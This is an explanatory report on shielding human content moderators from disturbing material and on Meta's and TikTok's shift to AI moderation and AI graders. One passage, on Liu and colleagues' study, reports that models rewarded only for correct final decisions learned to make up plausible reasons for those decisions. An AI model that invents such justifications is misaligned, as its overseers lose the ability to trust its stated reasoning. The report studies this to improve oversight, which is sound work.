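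The participants differed too. Working moderators see far worse material for far longer than online workers do in a single session, so a tool that does nothing in 35 minutes could still help over a year. It could also do harm, since the estimate for blur in the first 2026 experiment ranged from 6% fewer intrusive memories to 112% more. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

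It is also hard to choose the right strength for a fixed blur. The 2026 researchers used one light enough for people to recognise what was in the images, and it didn't protect them. With the stronger blur that Das and colleagues used, people made many more mistakes.

### Softer words

Blurring can't help reviewers of text, who have to read a threat to know what it says. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested hiding the group that a comment attacked and replacing offensive expressions with milder ones. For example, in a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", that word was replaced with "embarrassing moment".

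The researchers divided 80 Korean speakers, 11 of them with moderation experience, into four equal groups. One group saw the original comments, one saw comments with the target hidden, and one saw comments with milder wording. The fourth group saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original words. Everyone judged the same 100 comments, half of them hateful.

All three altered versions made the hateful comments seem less severe, but none reduced their effect on mood or fatigue. On a mood scale from −24 to 24, where higher is better, the average fell from 12.0 to 2.0 for people who saw the originals and from 10.4 to −0.3 for those with the full system. With 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large benefit, about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a moderate one.

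People with the full system caught 71% of the hateful comments, compared with 62% for those who saw the originals, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also took 25 minutes instead of 18, so a reviewer with a fixed number of items would spend about 40% longer on them.

Park et al. used human annotations to identify offensive expressions and chose the best of several AI-written paraphrases by hand. A working system would have to do both automatically. If it softened a real threat too much, the reviewer might approve it without clicking to see the original.

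Even so, three quarters of those who saw only the milder wording agreed that it protected their wellbeing. In the second 2026 experiment on images, about two thirds of the people who chose greyscale said it made the images less upsetting, but their mood and anxiety changed about as much as other people's. People who choose protection may be more sensitive to begin with, so greyscale may have helped some of them. Still, a company that only asks reviewers whether they like a tool could easily overestimate how much it protects them.

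### Cartoons and baby animals

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested six changes to video review in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*. They split 280 online workers into seven groups of 40 and showed them ten videos of car crashes with no visible injuries. The workers answered three factual questions about each crash, such as how many cars were involved. They also rated 20 emotions, ten of them negative, before and after the task.

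| Version | Negative emotions that rose | Correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blur | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Encouraging text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Encouraging videos | 6 | 22.9 |
| Pleasant clips between crashes | 1 | 21.1 |
| Crashes redrawn as cartoons | 0 | 13.2 |

The cartoon version seems best for viewers' emotions, but viewers answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Someone who can't count the cars in a crash probably can't tell whether a video shows a real killing, so this version would be useless for most moderation.

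The pleasant clips, which showed things like landscapes and baby animals, reduced accuracy only slightly. But the last clip came after the final crash, just before people rated their emotions, so it may only have cheered them up briefly. Lee and colleagues also tested each group separately for changes instead of comparing the groups with each other. An emotion can rise by a statistically significant amount in one group and fall just short of significance in another, even when the two groups barely differ. Lee and colleagues also had nine people try the pleasant clips and the cartoons over three days. Three weeks later, the participants reported no significant changes in their daily lives or emotions.

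Pleasant pictures may even backfire with experienced moderators. In *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022), 387 people, nearly all of whom had moderated before, judged abusive posts for about 45 minutes with regular 30-second breaks. During the breaks, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", and the others also saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes.

Among moderators with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures of animals or landscapes reported more fatigue, by almost half a standard deviation. They also reported more emotional distress, by 0.64 standard deviations for animals and 0.77 for landscapes. Less experienced moderators showed no reliable difference. Cook and colleagues conclude that the pictures also increased stress among experienced moderators, but their test for this effect was borderline.

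The researchers suggest that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocent people they were trying to protect, but the study didn't measure this. A simpler possible explanation is that the groups differed from the start. Because of a survey error, participants chose their own group by clicking one of three links labelled only by number, and they reported their distress only afterwards. The finding is a reason not to fill reviewers' breaks with cheerful pictures, but it's weak evidence that such pictures cause harm.

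### Imagining a pane of glass

Some guides advise journalists who work with traumatic images to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. This advice has some support from a review of 100 studies, which found that psychological distancing, such as recalling a bad experience as though from a few steps away, moderately reduces emotional reactions.

McDonough and colleagues tested the distancing advice on 202 online workers in a simulated moderation task. About half of them had to imagine a very thick pane of glass in front of each image, describe what the glass would look like at their own desk, and read three reminders during the task. They had about as many intrusive memories as the others, and their anxiety and mood were no better. The study was large enough to detect a benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller one. It also tested only a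 brief instruction, so it doesn't rule out that longer training in distancing would help.

Longer training has had little success so far. McDonough and colleagues describe a three-month resilience programme for moderators in which burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same and resilience fell slightly. The study compared only scores before and after the programme, so it can't show whether the moderators would have got worse without it, but these results give employers no reason to expect improvement.

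### Counselling and colleagues

Counselling is often recommended for moderators, but it isn't among the few tested interventions that McDonough and colleagues describe. Trauma-focused therapy is an established treatment for PTSD, so there is a strong case for offering it to reviewers who become ill. It's much less clear whether routine sessions with a workplace counsellor prevent illness.

The availability of counselling is also a problem. Das and colleagues cite a 2019 news report about a site in Austin, Texas, where five counsellors supported roughly 450 moderators. Giving each moderator one hour a month would take up about 21 hours of each counsellor's week, before any emergencies. Sama and its workers disagreed about whether individual sessions were available at all. An employer that promises counselling should therefore publish how long people wait for it and how many use it, and make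 sure managers can't find out who does.

Surveys link supportive colleagues and direct ways of coping to lower distress, but they don't show that an employer can reduce distress by organising group meetings or teaching a coping style. Employers can at least remove barriers to support, for example by giving reviewers paid time to talk and writing non-disclosure agreements that let them discuss their own reactions with family and doctors.

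Moderators who heard how their work had helped users were also less distressed, but general encouragement may not have the same effect. After people in the experiment by Lee and colleagues read that their work would help prevent accidents, nine of the ten negative emotions rose, more than in any other group. Telling a reviewer that a user they flagged last week got help would give them real information, but nobody has tested whether it protects them.

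### Fewer hours, paid skips and safer jobs

Changes to the job itself are the least tested measures, although there are good reasons for some of them. Many people recommend limiting daily exposure, but the surveys of moderators' distress can't show whether the limit should be, say, one hour or four.

Limiting how many disturbing items each reviewer sees may only spread the harm among more people. Ten reviewers who each see 200 items see 2,000 in total, as do twenty who each see 100. If every item adds the same risk, the expected harm is the same for both groups. If risk rises with the square of the number of items a person sees, spreading the work over twenty people halves the total harm. Rotation could also help by giving people time to recover. An employer could test whether limits reduce total harm by randomly assigning teams to different limits and keeping their pay the same.

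Reviewers who are allowed to skip items can lose money by doing so. A labeller who earns $15 an hour from five-minute tasks loses $1.25 by abandoning one at the end, unless the employer pays for skipped work. Quotas can similarly penalise salaried reviewers for skipping. Skipping can also bias the labels. If the people most upset by racist jokes skip them, the remaining judgments will come from people who mind them less. Employers should record how often people skip each kind of item, without penalising anyone, and find other willing reviewers whose views are similar to those of the people who skip.

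No one has tested whether job security reduces distress. But some of the harm that African moderators described came directly from expired work permits and unpaid rent, and employers don't need a trial to know that longer contracts would remove some of the fears these problems cause. Longer contracts would also make it safer to report symptoms or refuse a task, though they wouldn't stop nightmares about a video.

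### Warnings that workers helped design

Warnings are most useful when people can act on them. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to help design better warnings for online tasks, including labelling, moderation and red teaming. The participants were 15 task designers, 11 workers and three representatives of the platforms that connect the two groups. The researchers met each person separately for about an hour, partly so that workers could speak freely about the people who hire them.

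Participants described their own experiences, suggested an ideal warning and then criticised several mock-ups. The mock-ups varied in how specific the warning was, how much control the worker had and how much help the task designer got. In the simplest version, workers couldn't opt out. Others let them avoid all sensitive tasks, or only certain kinds, such as those involving cyberbullying and harassment. Some mock-ups gave designers AI tools that suggested a warning or sorted the task into a category.

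Workers wanted clear, specific warnings and a real choice about whether to do a task. Some designers feared that too much detail would put people off, while the platforms wanted to protect workers without intervening too much or losing participants. Some platforms already offer part of what workers wanted. Prolific lets researchers mark a study as sensitive and lets workers report tasks, and Amazon Mechanical Turk can restrict adult content to workers who have agreed to see it.

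The study shows what people want from warnings, but not whether warnings reduce harm. Qian and colleagues note that warnings on social media may make some people more anxious about what they will see. Without an opt-out, a warning can only prepare someone for the material, while a filter lets them avoid it. A useful trial would therefore compare a vague warning, a specific one, and a specific one with a paid opt-out. It should measure distress among people who leave as well as those who finish.

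### What a filter leaves for people

The surest way to keep an item from harming reviewers is not to show it to them. Software can remove items before review, but how much this helps depends on which items it removes.

The filter that Google tested on a live queue would mostly have removed harmless items. Suppose every violation is disturbing and a reviewer handles 700 items a shift. Before filtering, 10% of the items are violations, so each reviewer sees 70 disturbing items. Filtering raises the share to about 16%, so the company needs fewer reviewers, but each sees about 114.

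Suppose instead that software leaves the harmless items in the queue and decides 60% of the violations without human review. The share of violations in the queue falls to about 4%, and the reviewer sees 30 violations a shift. This protects reviewers much better, although some acceptable items will be wrongly removed. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of the remaining violations because they are rarer.

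The cases that software leaves for human reviewers are likely to be the hardest, such as a conversation that could be either a crime story or a plan for a real crime. They take longer to read, so 30 of them may be more upsetting than 30 obvious ones. People also have to check a sample of the software's decisions and hear appeals. Before the filter works, somebody may have to label disturbing examples, as Sama's workers did for OpenAI. A developer that counts only its own safety team's exposure would miss the exposure of outside workers like these.

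### What an AI developer could adopt now

A developer can start by removing unnecessary exposure. Software can recognise copies of material that someone has already judged, so nobody has to judge them again. Reviewers can see the classifier's reason and the relevant passage first, then open the rest of the conversation if they need it to decide. The developer can get second and third opinions on doubtful cases instead of on every violent one. A model could write some of the red-teamers' routine attacks, though people would still have to read at least some of the replies.

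For images, the hover blur is worth offering as an option because it costs little and didn't measurably reduce accuracy or speed, though the evidence that it helps is weak. Developers shouldn't make a fixed blur or cartoon rendering compulsory. For text, they could let reviewers hide or soften passages, but they should allow extra time and not expect reviewers' moods to improve. Resilience classes and asking reviewers to imagine glass between themselves and the material shouldn't replace reducing their exposure.

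Specific warnings, paid skips, breaks, confidential treatment and stable contracts are also reasonable to adopt now, mostly because they are fair rather than because they are proven to prevent illness. Reviewers should know what they are agreeing to, be able to refuse without losing pay, and get treatment if the job makes them ill.

A large developer could also supply much of the missing evidence. If it first introduced a new exposure limit or interface to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, it could compare the two groups over several months. It should measure symptoms such as intrusive memories as well as whether reviewers like the change. It should also record errors and what each reviewer saw, and keep following those who leave. Detecting a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 100 people in each group, fewer than half the moderators at that one site in Austin.

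## What changes when AI does most of the reviewing?

Filters, second opinions and blurred images are all designed for systems in which people make most of the decisions. That may no longer be the case at Meta and TikTok, which are replacing moderators with AI.

### Meta's plan speeds up

On 19 March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outsourcing firms. Each system would have to consistently outperform Meta's existing methods before replacing them. AI would handle repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

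According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the Financial Times reported in June that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests Meta used to send to people. Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The 90% is a share of tasks, although Hutchinson's headline applied it to staff. Reaching half within three months of the announcement would be very fast for a plan meant to take years, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says that Meta replaced that half in 2025. If so, much of the change came before the announcement.

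The Financial Times also reported that its sources thought Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the models did better work. It also rejected criticism from some employees, who said that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that Meta was moving too fast and lacked good measures of performance.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a similar account that employees gave the Guardian in November. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said that the AI struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. They gave no error rates, so we can't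 tell from their account how common wrongful removals are. But they should know how many colleagues they have lost, and their complaints resemble those from June.

### What Meta's test results leave out

In both June and November, Meta responded that its AI systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. In November it attributed these figures to its "latest tests", although by June it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. It isn't clear which model produced the figures.

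Meta also published several results in March.

| Area | Result | What outsiders would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual solicitation | Over 60% fewer mistakes and at least twice as many violations caught as by people | How many posts the AI and the people each checked |
| Theft of login details | 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many genuine messages the AI blocked |
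| Impersonation | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Whether less famous people benefited |
| Advertisements | 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | How many honest advertisers the AI blocked |

If the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts, the figures would also put an upper limit on the share of violations the reviewers found. The AI can't have found more than 100% of the violations, so if it found 10% more than the reviewers did, they found at most 91%, and at most half for sexual solicitation. But if the AI found more only because it checked more posts, the result is evidence of its greater reach and doesn't show that its judgment is better.

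Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying the system. Meta hasn't described the test set or explained how it decided which decisions were correct. The experienced reviewers' decisions may have served as the reference answers. If so, the AI could outperform ordinary moderators in the test while repeating the experienced reviewers' mistakes.

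Meta's announcements don't break the results down by language or difficulty either, and an average can hide large differences. Suppose people make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, while the AI makes mistakes on 8% of posts in widely used languages, which make up 90% of the test, and on 15% of posts in other languages. The AI's overall error rate would be 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, even though it would make 50% more mistakes than people in the less common languages. Meta's average and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate.

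Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures don't measure how well the systems work in each language.

### What Meta's critics want

The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded the following week. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues see potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure to horrific material for moderators. They warn that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that safeguards must keep up with sudden crises. They want Meta to publish its test results so that others can see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also call for independent oversight and offer to assess the systems themselves.

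In a June decision about a disabled Instagram account, the Oversight Board (2026) also asked Meta to disclose automation's role in account reviews and to prioritise human review of edge cases when users appeal.

In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be temporary. By July 2026, it had accepted that automated moderation was permanent. It agrees that AI could spare moderators some of the worst material and might eventually make fewer mistakes. But it wants AI to help human moderators rather than replace them, and companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, particularly in languages with little training data.

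Some of EFF's evidence concerns older technology. For example, EFF cites leaked documents saying that Meta's software for detecting terrorism wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. A current language model may do much better, but outsiders can't check that without results for each language.

The three organisations disagree most clearly about appeals. EFF wants human moderators to decide all of them, the Oversight Board asks for human review to be prioritised in edge cases, and Meta promises human decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Reviewing only edge cases costs less, but if Meta relies on the model that made the original decision to identify them, people may never see the cases where the model is confident and wrong.

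### TikTok's cuts

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says automated systems removed over 97% of them (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). In August 2025 the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it revealed plans to cut another 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department that includes moderation.

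TikTok said it made the Dublin cuts to adopt "the latest technological innovations", according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). The company also mentioned "business partnerships", so people at other firms may take over some of the work.

The 97% figure doesn't show that TikTok can manage with fewer moderators. The remaining 3% could be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months, and some of them may have reached a moderator because the software couldn't classify them. The figure also excludes videos that moderators watched and left up, and it includes both wrongful and correct removals. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from content the algorithms miss.

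### Fewer items, but harder ones

In 2025 Meta was already using language models to screen out some posts when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules. This let reviewers concentrate on "content that's more likely to violate", the company said in a statement quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Using AI to screen out the easy items shortens the human queue but makes the average item in it harder.

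The next table shows how this could affect a queue of 1,000 items if AI takes over 750 of the 800 easy ones. It assumes reviewers spend 20 seconds on each easy item and get 98% right, and spend two minutes on each hard item and get 80% right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items for people | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share of hard items | 20% | 80% |
| Average time per item | 40 seconds | 100 seconds |
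| Total reviewing time | 11.1 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 94.4% | 83.6% |

AI has taken over three quarters of the items but less than two fifths of the work. If the company then halved its workforce, the remaining reviewers would have 5.6 hours to do 6.9 hours of work, so they would have to rush the hard cases or leave some waiting. Meta's target of automating 90% of tasks therefore doesn't show how many reviewers Meta can do without.

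The reviewers' accuracy also falls by almost 11 percentage points, to 83.6%, although they are as skilled as before. A manager who compared that figure with the AI's score on easy items might decide to automate the rest of the queue too. For a fair comparison, the company would have to give the reviewers and the AI the same random sample of items.

Some of the remaining jobs involve supervising the AI. Meta says its experts will write the rules, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex decisions. The moderators who lose their jobs may not get this work. RMIT reports that advertisements for data labellers with PhDs are now fairly common, while Meta's decision to end a contract in February left more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya without jobs.

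People who audit an AI's decisions are likely to miss some of its mistakes because of automation bias and the low-prevalence effect. One precaution is to have them judge each item before they see the AI's decision.

### One mistake, thousands of posts

If 1,000 moderators each review a copy of the same harmless cartoon and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, about 900 copies will stay up. A single AI model will usually treat identical copies alike, so either all 1,000 stay up or all come down. Even if the model is wrong no more often than people are on average, each mistake can affect everyone who posts the same thing.

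Simpler software has already caused this problem. Meta keeps banks of banned images and automatically removes posts that match them. One bank contained a political cartoon of Colombian police beating a man, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, a copy of a 2022 article from The Verge. Of the 215 people who appealed the removals, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. The board warned that these banks can "amplify the impact of incorrect decisions by individual human reviewers".

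An image bank affects only pictures that match a banned one, but a language model that misclassifies a slang word can remove thousands of posts that have nothing else in common, which makes the pattern harder to spot.

One advantage of repeated mistakes is that a company can fix them all at once. Deleting the cartoon from the bank would have protected everyone who posted it later, while retraining 1,000 moderators takes much longer. But somebody has to notice the mistake first. Meta could, for example, automatically recheck any image after ten successful appeals. Since 98% of appeals over the cartoon succeeded, this rule would probably have caught the mistake after about ten appeals instead of 215.

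Missed violations are harder to discover because users can't appeal against a post they never saw. Platforms find them by sampling what people viewed, but Meta now also uses AI tools to measure prevalence. Suppose 200 of every million views are of violations that the enforcement model missed. People who recognise 80% of violations would count 160. A measurement model that misses the same violations might count almost none, and Meta would then report that its platform was nearly free of violations.

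### Why expert labels are scarce

Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise. As people make fewer decisions, Meta will have fewer new examples to train on, and the old ones may not reflect current slang or rules.

Getting better examples is slow. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how it works at Meta:

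1. Policy writers label a few hundred examples to set the standard.
2. They train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months.
3. The experts then produce a few hundred labels a week.
4. Many labels go through several rounds of correction, each adding several weeks.

Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and increases the cost of human labelling at least tenfold.

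The team therefore looked for ways to train models with fewer labels. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the experts' answers. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt each case several times and makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples often matched or beat fine-tuning with tens of thousands.

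On one task, 61 examples worked about as well as the full set of 677. The researchers chose the 61 by asking a model to judge each example six times and keeping those on which its answers varied. When a company uses so few examples, each label matters far more, because one wrong label is 1.6% of the set.

Liu and colleagues also removed the examples that the model got wrong all six times. They say this improved performance, but when they removed only these examples, the score combining precision and recall barely changed, going from 0.87 to 0.86. Some of these examples may have been mislabeled, and removing those makes sense. Others may have been cases that the model consistently misunderstood, which are the ones an expert most needs to see.

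When the researchers rewarded models only for the correct final decision, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some models learned to make up plausible reasons for their decisions. The team then added rewards for longer explanations and for reasoning that met a list of criteria based on the policy. An AI judge could do this grading. For one small model, the combined score rose from 0.49 to 0.61, although the margins of error overlap. Its precision was still only 54%, so almost half of the posts it flagged were acceptable. Meta's much larger models probably do better.

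The small models were also often nearly certain of their decisions, whether right or wrong, which makes it hard for a company to identify doubtful cases and send them to people. On one task, the researchers had a model make a first decision, answer questions about the evidence and then decide again. With the threshold set so that 90% of flagged posts were violations, the share of all violations that the model caught rose from 5% to 59%. The way a company asks for a decision can therefore greatly affect how much work it can safely give to AI.

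### When models grade other models

AI developers also need more expert judgments than people can supply. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does much of the grading. The developer writes principles, for example that an answer shouldn't help someone commit a crime. A model then reads two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer uses these choices instead of human preference labels to train a reward model. Developers can also have a model score answers against a rubric, as Meta's researchers did.

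Using AI graders removes some of the main causes of error and harm in human review. Human reviewers get tired by the end of a shift and can have nightmares about what they read, while an AI grader has neither problem and doesn't need seven minutes to compare each pair of long answers. Some people are still exposed to disturbing material because they label examples and test the models. According to RMIT, one worker who tested safety guardrails for Meta spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

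Developers still need people to check that the grader applies the principles correctly. Suppose experts have judged 500 answers and the AI grader agrees with them on 90%. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. But if only 20 of the answers are about medicine, the margin for medicine is about 13 points. The grader could be wrong about a fifth of medical answers without developers noticing from the test.

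Mistakes in the reference answers are more serious. If the experts share a misunderstanding that affects 2% of answers, a grader that copies them perfectly will score 100% on the test but misjudge 200,000 of the next ten million answers. A grader that avoids the experts' mistake will score only 98%, so the developer may choose the worse grader.

The risk is probably greatest in languages for which companies have hired few labellers. EFF cites a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistencies, bias and inaccuracies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few labellers who spoke the languages. A model trained on such data will learn the mistakes, and a test built from the same data won't expose them.

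### Do AI graders agree with experts?

What changes depends on the task. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. PaLM 2 usually matched Google's reviewers, and Jain and colleagues tested an AI that checked facts more accurately than people did.

AI graders do worse when people disagree with each other. They fell short of human researchers in TASTE and did about as well as chance on cases that Reddit's human moderators had disputed. A grader's high agreement with people on clear cases is therefore not a good reason to trust it with unclear ones.

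Asking the same grader repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI answered 50 times for each sentence and was still wrong about some sentences on which most of its answers agreed. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model's repeated answers more consistent, which is useful when the model is right but makes its mistakes harder to detect.

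Using graders from different companies should help more, but different models also make some of the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

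A developer who relies on AI graders should therefore keep paying experts to judge a random sample of answers, including ones on which all the graders agree. The experts should not see the AI's grades, and the sample should include enough answers to measure errors in each language and specialist subject. If the experts and the AI agree on 90% of answers, estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 answers per group. At 20 minutes per answer, 30 groups would take 1,400 hours. A large developer could afford this, but it is far more work than checking only the overall average.
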